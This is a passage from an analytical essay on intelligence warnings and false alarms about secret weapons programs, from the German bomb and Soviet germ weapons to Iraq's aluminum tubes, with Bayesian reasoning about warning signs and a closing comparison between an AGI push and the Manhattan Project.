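The American government has never accepted that Russia fully closed the program. According to Smithson, the State Department reported in 2020 that Russia had not documented eliminating the Soviet program or converting it to peaceful purposes, and that Russia had said in every annual treaty declaration since 1992 that it had nothing new to declare. In its 2025 assessment, the department found that Russia was "extensively modernizing" facilities it had inherited, including the institute at Sergiyev Posad. Zilinskas writes that since Vladimir Putin became president, senior Russian officials have gone back to saying that the Soviet program was purely defensive.

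Their retraction is plainly false, since Russia confessed in writing in 1992, but it does not prove that a weapons program exists today. In the excerpt that the Federation of American Scientists published, Leitenberg and Zilinskas called the situation "ambiguous and unsatisfactory", and the newer findings have done little to change that. A modern laboratory at a military institute could develop vaccines or weapons, and no foreign inspector has been inside to see which.

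## False alarms: the German bomb, an imagined American germ program, and Iraq

Western intelligence services could have avoided underestimating the Soviet germ program by treating every closed Soviet laboratory as a weapons plant, but most of their warnings would then have been wrong. The number of programs a service missed is therefore a poor measure of its skill unless we also know how often it raised false alarms.

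Suppose analysts are watching 100 foreign laboratories, five of which secretly make weapons. All five are heavily guarded, but so are 19 of the 95 innocent ones. If the analysts warn about every heavily guarded laboratory, they catch all five programs, but 19 of their 24 warnings are false. With a stricter test, they might give only five warnings, four of them correct, and miss one program. The better rule depends on what leaders do with a warning. A false warning does little harm if it leads only to more satellite photographs, but a great deal if it leads to a war.

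### The German bomb

Allied scientists had good reasons to fear a German bomb. German chemists had discovered that uranium atoms split, and Werner Heisenberg, one of the world's best physicists, had stayed in Germany. In the summer of 1939 Leo Szilard helped draft a letter, signed by Albert Einstein, to President Roosevelt. It warned that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had taken over, and that physicists in Berlin were repeating American work on uranium. Neither fact showed how large the German project was or would become.

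Roosevelt responded by setting up a committee with a tiny budget. The much larger American effort began only after the British MAUD report of 1941 gave good reason to think a bomb was possible. The report also increased the fear of a German bomb, because German physicists could presumably work out whatever British physicists had.

According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*, the Germans had decided by the end of 1942 that a bomb project was unlikely to succeed, and they never expanded their research to an industrial scale. Britain may have had evidence of this. Military History Now's *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (2018) says that a source at the Norwegian plant supplying Germany with heavy water reported that shipments in the summer of 1942 were going to only two addresses, a physics institute in Berlin and a quinine factory in Leipzig. The article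 concludes that German work was still experimental, and that the British might have prevented the atomic age by telling the Americans this.

That claim is too strong. In early 1942 American uranium research was also scattered among university laboratories, so a German spy who traced its supplies could have drawn the same comforting conclusion just before the Army took over. The British also weren't reassured enough by the evidence to leave the plant alone, and in February 1943 Norwegian saboteurs they had trained blew up its heavy water equipment.

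General Groves sent a team called Alsos to Europe to find out how far the Germans had got. Its scientific leader was Samuel Goudsmit, a Dutch-born physicist who knew many of the German scientists. In November 1944, in newly captured Strasbourg, the team searched the papers of Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, one of Heisenberg's closest colleagues. Goudsmit concluded from them that Germany had no bomb and was not close to one. In April 1945 the team reached the last German experimental reactor, which was in a cave at Haigerloch in southwest Germany and had used only about a ton and a half of uranium.

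Lowenhaupt writes that the German scientists were poorly coordinated and had "paltry official backing". They had come close to a self-sustaining chain reaction, which the Americans achieved in December 1942. They had also designed two pilot plants for heavy water and experimented with separating uranium-235, but none of their separation methods was near production.

Preston (2017) argues that the Allies learned only shortly before Germany's surrender that it posed no nuclear threat, and that fear of the worst case drove them to build a bomb first. Goudsmit knew there was no threat about six months before the surrender, but by then the Manhattan Project no longer depended on it. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, left Los Alamos at the end of 1944 because there was no German bomb to deter, but almost all his colleagues stayed.

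The false alarm also affected how the Americans guarded their secret. Wellerstein (2013) explains in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?* that much of the secrecy was meant to keep the Germans from learning of the project. The spies who got in, however, were working for the Soviet Union. The exaggerated fear of a German bomb also helped start the American program, and the Soviet crash program was a response to the American bomb.

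### An American germ program that did not exist

In 1941 Beria had suspected the British of inventing a weapons project to mislead him, and thirty years later the Americans did invent one. From 1965, according to Leitenberg, the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American research on chemical and germ weapons. After President Nixon renounced germ weapons in November 1969, they used a double agent to tell Moscow that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive program. The National Security Council and the CIA found out only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of the year.

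Leitenberg and Zilinskas wrote in their 2012 history that the deception "may have led to the massive expansion" of Soviet work on anthrax, according to the Bangor Daily News. Two years later Leitenberg told Congress that it had not affected the Soviet decision to violate the treaty. The two statements are compatible, because Soviet leaders could have decided to break the treaty for other reasons and still have made more anthrax because they thought the Americans were making it.

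Leitenberg based his conclusion partly on interviews with former Politburo staff, diplomats and senior scientists from the program. He also notes that the Central Committee papers he obtained never mention the American messages. That is weak evidence, because the papers date from 1986 to 1992, long after the Soviet leadership approved the expansion at the end of 1971. The approval came only months after the messages stopped, so they may have had some influence. But Ovchinnikov's lobbying explains the decision well enough without them, and I think the deception played at most a supporting part.

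It is also hard to know who in Moscow believed the story. Soviet propagandists had been inventing accusations about American germ warfare since 1949, so what officials said is a poor guide to what they thought. Between 1971 and 1992 Soviet intelligence never located a site where the supposed American work was going on, which should have made it doubt that the program existed. But the Soviets were hiding their own program behind civilian institutes, and some may have assumed the Americans were doing the same.

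### Iraq before 1991 and in 2002

In November 1990, shortly before the Gulf War, American analysts judged that Iraq would probably not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because they had not detected a formal, coordinated program. After the war they learned that Iraq did have such a program and that it was much closer to a bomb than almost anyone had expected. The *Case Study* in the 2005 report of the WMD Commission, a presidential panel led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, calls the discovery humbling and says it influenced American assessments for years.

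The analysts were nevertheless cautious through the 1990s. In October 1997 they thought Iraq would need five to seven years to make enough material for a bomb, but could not say whether it had started. Saddam Hussein shut out the international inspectors in 1998, which gave Iraq more opportunity to work in secret, but in December 2000 the analysts still saw no sign that it had taken major steps.

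Less than two years later the agencies changed their minds. In an October 2002 estimate, most of them judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program and would probably have a weapon within the decade. Their most important evidence was an order for aluminum tubes. After the invasion the Iraq Survey Group, the team sent to find the weapons, concluded that Iraq had ended the program in 1991 and that its ability to restart the program had declined ever since.

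### The aluminum tubes

In 2001 American intelligence learned that Iraq was trying to buy 60,000 tubes of a very strong aluminum alloy called 7075-T6. The CIA thought they were for gas centrifuges. A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas in a tube, called a rotor, so fast that the heavier uranium-238 collects toward the wall, leaving the gas near the middle richer in uranium-235. The rotor must be strong enough not to break and light enough for its bearings to support.

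The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) compares the tubes with those for Iraq's Nasser 81 artillery rocket and with known centrifuge designs. Gernot Zippe and Jesse Beams were pioneers of the centrifuge.

| Tube | Length (mm) | Inner diameter (mm) | Wall thickness (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq's order of 2001 | 900 | 74.4 | 3.3 |
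| Rocket tubes Iraq declared in 1996 | 900 | 74.4 | 3.3 |
| Closest Zippe rotor | 332 | 74.2 | 1 |
| Beams rotor | about 900 | 69.85 | 3.175 |

The rocket tubes were also made of 7075-T6. The CIA wrote in July 2001 that the dimensions of the new tubes matched Zippe's design, but only the inner diameter came close. A chart in the 2002 estimate left out the rocket tubes and listed the wall thickness of Zippe's design as 2.8 millimeters. When Energy Department analysts asked Zippe, he said it was never more than 1 millimeter.

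The Energy Department, which runs the American nuclear weapons laboratories, had disagreed with the CIA from the start. On 11 April 2001, one day after the CIA's first assessment, the department's analysts wrote that the tubes were more likely for conventional weapons, although they had not yet identified a weapon that matched them. By 9 May they had identified one, the Nasser rocket. Iraq had held 160,000 tubes for it in 1989 and had 66,737 in 1996.

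The CIA's confidence depended partly on the Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the government's experts on conventional weapons, who thought the tubes were very unlikely to be for rockets. But the center's two main rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of the Nasser 81 or that lightweight rockets commonly use this alloy. A CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Medusa, the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied. The WMD Commission found that the CIA refused in September 2002 because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges. The CIA's centrifuge analyst, however, told the senators that he had asked the foreign government concerned twice and got nothing.

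Supporters of the centrifuge theory also cited the price, up to $17.50 a tube, as a sign of a special project, but an American manufacturer quoted the Energy Department $19.27 for similar tubes. The tolerances (the errors in size that Iraq would accept) were a better argument, because they were tighter than a simple rocket needed. But Pentagon rocket engineers told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that inexperienced designers tend to ask for more precision than they need. The Iraqis would also have had to machine away most of the wall to turn the tubes into Zippe rotors, which would have spoiled the precision they had ordered.

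The CIA replied that Iraq would build what it could rather than what was best, and that thick walls suited the Beams design, which Iraqi engineers had once tried without foreign help. This was a reasonable point about a country under sanctions, but no one, including the Americans, had used Beams centrifuges to enrich uranium on a production scale. When Energy Department analysts asked which design Iraq had chosen, the CIA's analyst said the Iraqis were "tricky" and that he could not speculate.

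The size of the order did not fit a centrifuge program well either. The Energy Department calculated that Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 of these inefficient machines to make material for one bomb a year, but Iraq was seeking enough tubes for at least 100,000. Each rotor would also have needed two end caps and two bearings, and the senators saw no intelligence that Iraq was trying to buy them. If Iraq had planned to make those parts itself, it would have had to hide a very large manufacturing effort.

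The CIA then hired contractors to spin the tubes. They first reported that a piece of tube had run for two hours at 90,000 revolutions a minute, the speed a centrifuge would need. A corrected report cut the time to 65 minutes and showed that only one sample in 31 tests had reached that speed without apparent damage. The Energy Department objected that a rotor must run at full speed for years and needs a wide margin of safety. When asked why the CIA had not consulted the department, the centrifuge analyst said, "We were trying to prove some things that we wanted to prove".

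Some facts did not fit the rocket explanation easily either. The Iraq Survey Group found that Iraq's rocket makers had long used less precise tubes, and that just before the war they were accepting lower-quality ones made in Iraq. It concluded that the engineers had tightened the specifications because they feared their demanding boss and had no time to find out why their rockets were inaccurate. An analyst in Washington could hardly have guessed this from measuring a tube. International inspectors learned much of it by interviewing an Iraqi engineer and matching his requests for design changes to the orders sent abroad. In March 2003, before the invasion, their director told the United Nations that they had found no evidence that the tubes were meant for anything but rockets.

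Brookings' *Technical Difficulties* calls the Energy Department "the only consistent bright spot." The department deserves that praise for its work on the tubes, but it still agreed with the majority that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program, citing other purchases and reports that Iraq was seeking uranium from Niger. Those reports came from forged documents, one of which gave the wrong day of the week for a date. Only the State Department's intelligence bureau rejected the overall conclusion, because it thought the evidence did not add up to a compelling case.

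### Whether the earlier miss caused the later mistake

In 2002 analysts worried about "a surprise similar to the one in 1991", as the National Intelligence Council, which coordinates the agencies' joint estimates, later put it. Iraq had fooled them once, so they discounted signs that it was telling the truth. The CIA dismissed Iraq's statement that the tubes were for rockets as a cover story, and when agents found little evidence of a program, it partly blamed Iraqi concealment. Reasoning this way, analysts could have explained away any discovery that contradicted their theory about the tubes.

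The same thing happened with germ weapons. Before the Gulf War, analysts thought Iraq might have made up to 1,000 liters of germ agents, and in 1995 Iraq admitted to more than 30,000. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the Defense Intelligence Agency passed on almost 100 reports from an Iraqi engineer, code-named Curveball, who described mobile germ factories. American analysts had no direct access to him because he was a foreign service's source. They relied largely on his reports when they went from saying Iraq could have germ weapons to saying it had them. He had made the factories up, and the commission found that CIA analysts trusted him too much because his stories matched what they already believed.

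The 1991 miss cannot be the whole explanation. Analysts remembered it just as well in 1997 and 2000, when they reported no firm evidence of a revived program. The State Department's analysts knew the same history in 2002 and still dissented. The miss seems to have made other analysts more willing to believe in a program once the inspectors had left and the tubes had been found.

Political pressure might be another cause. The commission found no evidence of it, and analysts told the commissioners that nobody had made them change a judgment. But an Energy Department analyst admitted that his department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say that Iraq was not rebuilding its program. His admission suggests that a coming war can put pressure on analysts even if nobody gives them an order.

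The agencies drew the wrong lesson from 1991. They had missed the program because they knew too little about Iraq, and they still knew too little in 2002. Accepting weaker evidence reduced the risk of another miss but raised the risk of a false alarm, and only better evidence could have reduced both.

### Diagnostic and ambiguous purchases

A purchase is *diagnostic* if a country is much more likely to make it with a secret program than without one. In 2002 the CIA correctly told policymakers that every agency agreed the tubes could work in centrifuges. But the order was not diagnostic, because Iraq's rocket factory had used identical tubes for years and would probably have wanted more whether or not Saddam was building a bomb. The Bitterfeld calcium, by contrast, was far purer than any ordinary customer needed.

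An unusually large order for a common product can be a sign of a secret weapons program. In 1988 Iraq's Health Ministry ordered about 40 tons of growth media, the nutrients laboratories use to grow bacteria, from a British company. Smithson reports that the shipment went to the germ weapons program. Hospitals use growth media by the kilogram, so a supplier who knew the trade could have found the order strange without knowing anything about weapons.

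Analysts therefore need to know an item's innocent use at least as well as its forbidden one. In 2002 the Army's rocket specialists had not looked up the measurements of Iraq's own rocket, though the Energy Department had published them a year earlier.

A government that understands this could order weapons parts with the same dimensions as a harmless product, and the CIA suspected Iraq of doing roughly that. But United Nations sanctions barred Iraq from importing such tubes for any purpose, so calling them rocket parts would not have got a shipment through. The suspicion would have been much harder to dismiss if Iraq had been free to buy tubes for rockets.

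## Which signs gave warning across the cases, and why surprises occurred

The Bitterfeld calcium and the Iraqi tubes were both unusual orders for metal, but only the calcium was good evidence of a bomb program. The table lists them with the signs from the other cases, grouped into purchases, people and publications, sites, physical traces, human sources and declared intentions.

| Case | Signs available | When they appeared | Believed? | Response |
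|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union watching the Manhattan Project | Publications (silent journals); human sources (MAUD report, later Los Alamos) | 1940 to 1945 | By Flerov and Kurchatov; Beria suspected a trap | Small laboratory in 1943, crash program in August 1945 |
| Allies watching Germany | Purchases (uranium, heavy water); people (Heisenberg and colleagues) | 1939 to 1942 | Yes, and too readily until late 1944 | Sabotage in Norway; a faster American program |
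| United States watching the Soviet bomb program | Purchases (calcium); people (German scientists); sites (plutonium plant); human sources | June 1945 to July 1949 | Yes, but the most probable date stayed at mid-1953 | Export controls; a sabotage plan nobody carried out |
| First Soviet test | Physical traces (radioactive dust) | Five days after the test | Yes, by almost all the experts within two weeks | Truman's announcement |
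| India, 1974 | Human sources (warnings of a test); people (absent laboratory staff); sites (unexamined photographs) | From early 1972 | Mostly not | None |
| India, 1995 | Sites (cables, trucks, crowds) | Weeks before a possible test | Yes, though officials doubted that Rao would test | Démarche; no test followed |
| India, 1998 | Declared intentions (BJP manifesto); sites (last-minute preparations) | Months before; hours before | No; nobody looked at the last photographs in time | General appeals for restraint |
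| Soviet germ program | Sites (Aral Sea island); physical traces (Sverdlovsk deaths); human sources (Pasechnik, Alibek) | 1940s; 1979; 1989 and 1992 | In part before 1989, widely afterward | Public accusations, then a private démarche and inspections |
| Imagined American germ program | Human sources (an American double agent) | 1969 to 1971 | By some Soviet officials | Possibly more Soviet anthrax |
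| Iraq before 1991 | Purchases (bacterial growth media); few recognized nuclear signs | 1988 onward | Analysts saw no coordinated nuclear program | None before the Gulf War |
| Iraq, 2002 | Purchases (aluminum tubes); human sources (Curveball) | 2000 to 2001 | By most American agencies | Invasion |

The clearest signs mostly came late. American planes picked up radioactive dust that left little doubt, but only after the explosion, and Pasechnik defected 16 years after Biopreparat was founded. The early signs usually also had an innocent explanation. The MAUD report is the main exception, since it was early, detailed and correct, but it took a physicist to recognize how good it was.

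### What each kind of sign could reveal

Bollfrass reports in Good Authority that intelligence services judged import-heavy nuclear programs less accurately than others, even though foreign suppliers keep records of purchases and may have no reason to protect the buyer's secret. One possible explanation is that a country that buys finished equipment can skip some of the slow stages analysts would use to date its progress. British and American intelligence were watching A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani engineer who later sold nuclear technology abroad, when he was still an importer, but they underestimated Pakistan's progress. Intelligence about his network did expose Libya's program in 2004. Bitterfeld was an unusually favorable case because the Americans had many informants at a single factory and no other customer needed the product so pure.

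Noticing absent people and missing papers required very few resources, but it did require specialists such as Flerov and Pinajian, and neither man could tell how far the secret work had progressed.

Photographs were most useful at Pokhran, where analysts knew the site and what test equipment looked like. They revealed much less about germ laboratories. Inspectors can help even when they see only declared sites. Bollfrass found that stricter international inspections of civilian nuclear plants tended to improve intelligence estimates, and he argues that secret weapons work is much harder to hide when inspectors are in the country, even if they are only checking the accounts. But Iraq admitted inspectors throughout the 1980s and still hid its enrichment program from them.

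Human sources gave the best warnings and some of the most misleading, including those from Curveball and the American double agent. Only a person could tell the Soviets what the MAUD committee had concluded, or tell the British what Biopreparat was for. The difference was largely whether anyone could check what the source said. Kurchatov could compare stolen measurements with his own, while American analysts could not even question Curveball directly.

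Declared intentions are the easiest evidence to collect and the easiest for analysts to dismiss as talk. Bollfrass found that formal diplomatic commitments were rich in information, partly because analysts could see which restrictions a government refused to accept. India's refusal to sign the nuclear test ban treaty in 1996 was one such sign. But declarations reveal little about ability. Pakistan and North Korea were fairly open about wanting the bomb, and American analysts still underestimated how well they could build one.

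### How much one sign should change a belief

The value of any sign depends on how often it appears where there is no program. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, a decision-analysis study that revisits Pearl Harbor, treats warning as a problem of updating beliefs. An analyst starts with a *prior probability*, her belief before the new evidence, and revises it as signals come in.

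Suppose an intelligence service thinks there is a 5 percent chance that a country has a secret program. It then learns that the country has put armed guards around a laboratory. Suppose also that 80 percent of countries with a program do this, and 20 percent of countries without one. Among 1,000 such countries, 50 would have a program, and 40 of those would post guards. But 190 of the 950 innocent countries would post guards too. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a program given the guards is

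(0.05 × 0.80) / (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.20) = 0.04 / 0.23, or about 17 percent.

Now suppose the service discovers an order for a very pure chemical. Suppose also that 60 percent of countries with a program place such an order, and 1 percent of countries without one do. The same calculation puts the chance that the country has a program at 0.03 / 0.0395, or about 76 percent. The service would miss more programs by looking for the order than by looking for the guards, but the order is much stronger evidence. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the two rates, which is 4 for the guards and 60 for the order.

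Finding no guards is slightly more reassuring than finding no order. If the service looks for guards and finds none, the probability falls from 5 percent to 1.3 percent, compared with 2.1 percent if it looks for the order and finds none.

The analyst's prior also matters. An analyst who already puts the chance of a program at 50 percent will reach 80 percent from the guards alone. The memory of 1991 probably raised the priors of the analysts who judged Iraq's tubes in 2002.

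Several weak signs can together be strong evidence if they are independent. Three such signs, each as weak as the guards, would raise a probability of 5 percent to 77 percent. But signs often occur together. In the Soviet Union, guards, travel bans and police informers were all common throughout military science, so an analyst who had found one learned little from finding the others.

No real analyst knows these percentages, because there have been too few secret programs to measure how often they produce a given sign. Analysts can often more easily find out how common the sign is without such a program. In 1947, for example, the Americans asked how much calcium an industrial country would use if it were not making uranium. Even with a good probability estimate, an analyst must decide whether to raise the alarm at once or wait for more evidence. In *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security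 Crises*, that choice depends partly on how quickly the crisis is developing.

### Causes of surprise in the cases

The same arithmetic helps sort the causes of surprise. Concealment makes a real program less likely to show a sign, while civilian cover makes the sign more common among innocent institutions. Signs go unread when a program is a low priority, and unshared when agencies are divided. Mirror-imaging and trust in bottlenecks lead analysts to draw the wrong conclusion from evidence they already have.

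India's work at night in 1998 is the clearest example of *concealment*, an explanation that Biopreparat and Iraq before 1991 also support. Concealment accounts well for what satellites missed, but it cannot explain why analysts gave so little weight to a published manifesto.

*Civilian cover* mattered most at Biopreparat, and Iraq used it on a smaller scale when it ordered growth media through its Health Ministry. None of the hidden nuclear programs here depended on it as much, but programs that also produce energy are harder to judge, which suggests that civilian uses make weapons work harder to recognize there too.

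The evidence for *low priority* as an explanation is strong in the Indian cases and for germ weapons in the 1970s. It is weak for the Soviet bomb, which a small group of specialists studied full time. The explanation does not apply to Iraq in 2002, when the subject received intense attention.

*Trusted bottlenecks* have the narrowest support as an explanation. The Soviet bomb is the main case, and even there the supposed ore shortage affected the forecast of the stockpile more than the forecast of when the first bomb would be ready. Houghton (2014), in *(W)Archives*, blames a broader belief that Soviet industry could not build a bomb soon, which he calls industrial hubris. That belief could explain the three extra years the analysts allowed for Soviet delays. The German physicists made a related mistake when they failed to work out how little uranium-235 a bomb needed.

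*Mirror-imaging* appears in almost every case, from the American expectation that the Soviets would replace calcium with magnesium to the belief that a nuclear power would not want germ weapons. This is some reason to distrust it as an explanation, because after any surprise a critic can usually find an assumption that the analysts shared with their countrymen. The most convincing examples are physical, such as the Aral Sea island that analysts doubted was a proving ground because it did not look like an American one, since the records show exactly what the analysts were comparing.

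*Divided agencies* are harder to judge as a cause of surprise. In 1974 analysts asked for photographs of the Indian desert, but the interpreters never studied the images for them. In 1949 the CIA's estimates office was still forecasting a Soviet bomb for 1953 while other officials were studying debris from a Soviet test. Vince Houghton makes division the central explanation in his book *The Nuclear Spies*. According to Jackson's summary in *Book Review Roundtable*, Houghton argues that American intelligence succeeded against the German project because General Groves controlled the whole effort, and failed against the Soviet one because nobody had that control.

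These are only two cases, and they differ in other ways. Groves's scientists could follow an advancing army into German laboratories and read the files, which nobody could do in the Urals. His organization was also slow to establish that there was no German bomb. And dividing the work among agencies did some good in 2002. The Energy Department got the tubes right, and the State Department rejected the case for a revived nuclear program, because each had its own analysts and could dissent from the CIA. A single office would have been less likely to lose a photograph, but it might also have produced no dissents.

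### Signals, assumptions and collection

Most later theories of surprise respond to Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962). According to the National WWII Museum's *US Intelligence Failures at Pearl Harbor*, American codebreakers had solved an important Japanese diplomatic code in 1940, but the Japanese attack of December 1941 still came as a complete surprise. Wohlstetter distinguished *signals*, the evidence that pointed to the attack, from *noise*, the irrelevant or misleading evidence around them. She thought Washington had plenty of signals but missed them among the noise.

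The CIA's *Book review of Pearl Harbor* quotes the main steps of Wohlstetter's argument. A signal that looks obvious afterward is "obscure and pregnant with conflicting meanings" beforehand, and people tend to notice evidence that fits what they already expect. Nothing had happened after earlier alerts in June, July and October 1941. Only a few officials saw the decoded Japanese messages, briefly, and each assumed that the others would interpret them the same way. The last estimates before the attack listed possible British and Dutch targets but not Pearl Harbor. Japan did not make its final decision to attack until the last minute, so for much of the year there was no firm decision to discover.

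India fits this account closely. Earlier test preparations had come to nothing, as the alerts of 1941 had, and in 1974 each office assumed that another was looking into India's intentions. The CIA's reviewer, L. B. Kirkpatrick, thought that postwar reforms had substantially eliminated many of the weaknesses Wohlstetter described, but the unread photographs of Pokhran suggest he was too optimistic. Her theory also assumes that the signals are there to find, and the Americans had very few signals of Biopreparat's size until a director defected.

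Erik Dahl challenges that assumption in *Intelligence and Surprise Attack*. He compared successful attacks with ones that governments prevented, and concluded that prevention depends less on imagination or "connecting the dots" than on precise, tactical intelligence and leaders willing to use it. According to a review from Air University Press, he also disputes the claim that Washington had enough intelligence before Pearl Harbor. Wohlstetter partly conceded this, writing that officials did not know the hour, the date or the full list of targets.

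Dahl has an advantage in method, because a study of failures alone cannot show what successful warning requires. Pokhran in 1995 supports him, since the Americans had specific photographs and a State Department willing to act on them. Beria's conduct in 1941 does too, since the intelligence was superb but the leader was not receptive. Iraq fits his argument less well, because in 2002 leaders were willing to act on precise reports, and the reports were wrong. Preventing an attack and avoiding a needless war require different things from a leader. Precise tactical intelligence also tends to arrive near the end, which may be soon enough to stop a bombing or a nuclear test but is very late for a program that takes years.

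Collecting more intelligence does not always improve warning either. Best notes that agencies find it easier to justify expensive systems that gather data than the analysts needed to read it. In 1998, an agent close to Vajpayee would have been more useful than an extra satellite, which would mostly have added to the photographs that nobody examined.

The political scientist Robert Jervis mainly blames analysts' reasoning. He reviewed the CIA's failure to foresee the fall of the Shah of Iran in 1979 and later compared it with the errors over Iraq. He argues that analysts often leave their assumptions unstated, do not test rival explanations, and pay too little attention when expected evidence is missing. The absence of Iraqi orders for centrifuge end caps and bearings is an example.

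Jervis's remedy would probably have improved the 2002 estimate mainly by lowering its confidence, rather than by reversing its conclusion, since even the State Department's dissenters did not claim to know that Iraq had no nuclear program. It would have helped less with Soviet germ weapons, where analysts in 1985 reasoned fairly well but lacked proof.

An article from the Hoover Institution argues that explanations like these neglect the weaknesses of organizations. Its example is the American estimate of 19 September 1962 on Cuba. The analysts knew that about 70 ships had brought weapons and construction equipment since mid-July, three or four times the total for the first half of the year, but they still judged that Moscow was unlikely to install nuclear missiles. Best quotes Sherman Kent, who oversaw the estimate, blaming the human habit of choosing "the comforting hypothesis". His explanation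 fits Cuba but cannot be a general law, because officials also embraced frightening hypotheses about the German bomb and the Iraqi arsenal.

Richard Betts, another political scientist, doubts that any reform can end such failures. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), he argues in *Enemies of Intelligence* that even the best intelligence services will sometimes fail badly. He says improving one part of the system usually damages another, so reformers should make small changes and expect limited results. Of the cases here, Iraq supports his view best, because the fear of another miss contributed to a false alarm.

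### The cases against the systematic counts

A list of famous failures cannot settle these arguments. Friedman (2014) points out in *Assessing Estimative Accuracy* that American intelligence has never systematically scored its own estimates, and that post-mortems on conspicuous errors do not support general conclusions about accuracy. Abbot Smith of the CIA had noticed the same habit in the senior officials he wrote for, who he thought tended to judge all the estimates by the two or three that mattered most to them.

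The political scientists Alexander Montgomery-Amo and Adam Mount studied estimates of whole nuclear programs. *Misunderestimation* (2006), apparently an early version of their study, covers 16 of the 25 states thought to have tried to build nuclear weapons. It classes American judgments of each program's progress as too high, too low or correct, and finds that overestimates were much more common than either underestimates or correct judgments. By 2010, according to Koch, Montgomery-Amo counted nine overestimates out of 16, in cases ranging from Germany in the 1940s to Iraq in the 1990s. He thinks the main cause is that estimates tend to follow existing policy.

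Later evidence weakened one of his examples. He noted that American warnings about uranium enrichment in North Korea grew more ominous as relations worsened after 2001, and he doubted the claim that the program was developed. In November 2010, a few months after he presented this, North Korea showed visiting American scientists a hall full of centrifuges. The plant does not prove that the 2002 warnings were accurate at the time, but an estimate that follows policy can still be roughly right.

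Bollfrass found the opposite, with underestimates ten times as common as overestimates since the 1960s. The difference more likely comes from how the two studies counted than from what they studied, since both looked at countries' progress toward a bomb. The other study gives a single verdict on each country, so a brief exaggeration of a small program counts as much as decades of estimates about a large one, whereas Bollfrass gives success rates for estimates. His comparison also included West and East German intelligence, and continental European services got half of their estimates wrong.

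His figure of well over 90 percent for the Americans and British should also be read with caution, because a high score can come from easy questions. In an old story, a British Foreign Office researcher who served from 1903 to 1950 told colleagues every year that their predictions of war were mistaken. He was wrong only twice, a success rate of about 96 percent.

*Learning to Predict Proliferation* (Miller 2021) avoids part of this problem by publishing both kinds of error. Miller scored judgments in American estimates from 1957 to 1966 about whether foreign countries wanted nuclear weapons. A judgment counted as correct if analysts gave odds above 50 percent and the country pursued weapons in the stated period, usually ten years, or if they gave lower odds and it did not. He found 199 judgments clear enough to test, and close to 80 percent were right. He left out another 54 because words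 such as "could" or "might" made them impossible to score. With those included, about 62 percent of the judgments were both clear and correct.

The average doesn't show how much the false alarm rate fell. Results in the online appendix for *Learning to Predict Proliferation* can be rearranged into rates like those in the invented example. In 1957 and 1958, analysts predicted a weapons effort in 18 of the 25 judgments where none followed, a false alarm rate of 72 percent. They would have done better by answering "no" every time. Between 1960 and 1966, the rate fell to 8 percent. The share of real efforts they missed barely changed, from 22 percent to 23 percent.

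This is important evidence against the gloomier reading of Betts. If reducing one kind of error always increased the other, fewer false alarms should have led to more misses, but they didn't. Miller credits learning from early mistakes and finds other explanations weak. President Kennedy's greater interest in the problem came after the improvement had begun, and the new Corona satellites mostly photographed countries other than the American allies for which estimates improved. Accuracy rose by about 70 percentage points for countries that the Americans had made intelligence targets in 1958, and by a statistically uncertain 14 points for the rest, so attention may well have helped. But all 199 judgments come from only seven yearly estimates, and the largest jump in accuracy came between the 1958 and 1960 estimates, so it is hard to separate the effect of learning from anything else that changed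 in those two years.

Miller's figures also show how analysts can usually be right and still be badly surprised. They were right in 83 percent of their judgments about India, yet India's 1974 test caught the US government unprepared. A correct forecast that a country will seek the bomb sometime in the next ten years gives no warning of when it will test one. When analysts predicted a narrower period, they were about 34 percentage points less likely to be right, after allowing for other differences between the countries.

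In the 1950s they were also far too confident. Of the 14 judgments they expressed as certainties in 1957 and 1958, only six were correct. In the 1960s, 29 out of 31 were correct. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) analyzes more than 60,000 probability judgments by nearly 2,000 national security officials and finds that the officials were still overconfident, although two minutes of training improved their performance significantly. Such training might have made the mid-1953 forecast or the Iraq estimate more tentative, but it would not have revealed what was inside the buildings at Stepnogorsk.

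## Whether an AGI push resembles a secret weapons program

On 19 November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, reported that this was the top of its 32 recommendations. The commission defined AGI as systems that match or exceed people in every cognitive domain and would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task".

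Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025, according to *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons 2026), an article critical of such analogies. *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a growing number of similar calls in government and industry. People who want to restrain AI also borrow from nuclear history. Gibbons mentions proposals to create an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency and to draw lessons from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

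The commission's comparison was about urgency and central direction, and the would-be regulators are thinking of inspectors and treaties. Neither group was asking whether a foreign government could detect the work. Four features of the Manhattan Project matter for warning: particular leaders decided to start it, the Army ran it, a test marked its success, and almost nobody outside was supposed to know. An AGI push could be just as urgent without having any of these features. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, would rather copy the Apollo program, because it involved the whole of society. President Kennedy announced Apollo's goal in a speech to Congress, so the Soviet Union could learn of it without spies.

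### What the Genesis Mission pays for

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025. An opinion article in the South China Morning Post quotes the order's description of the mission as "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project" and calls the comparison misleading.

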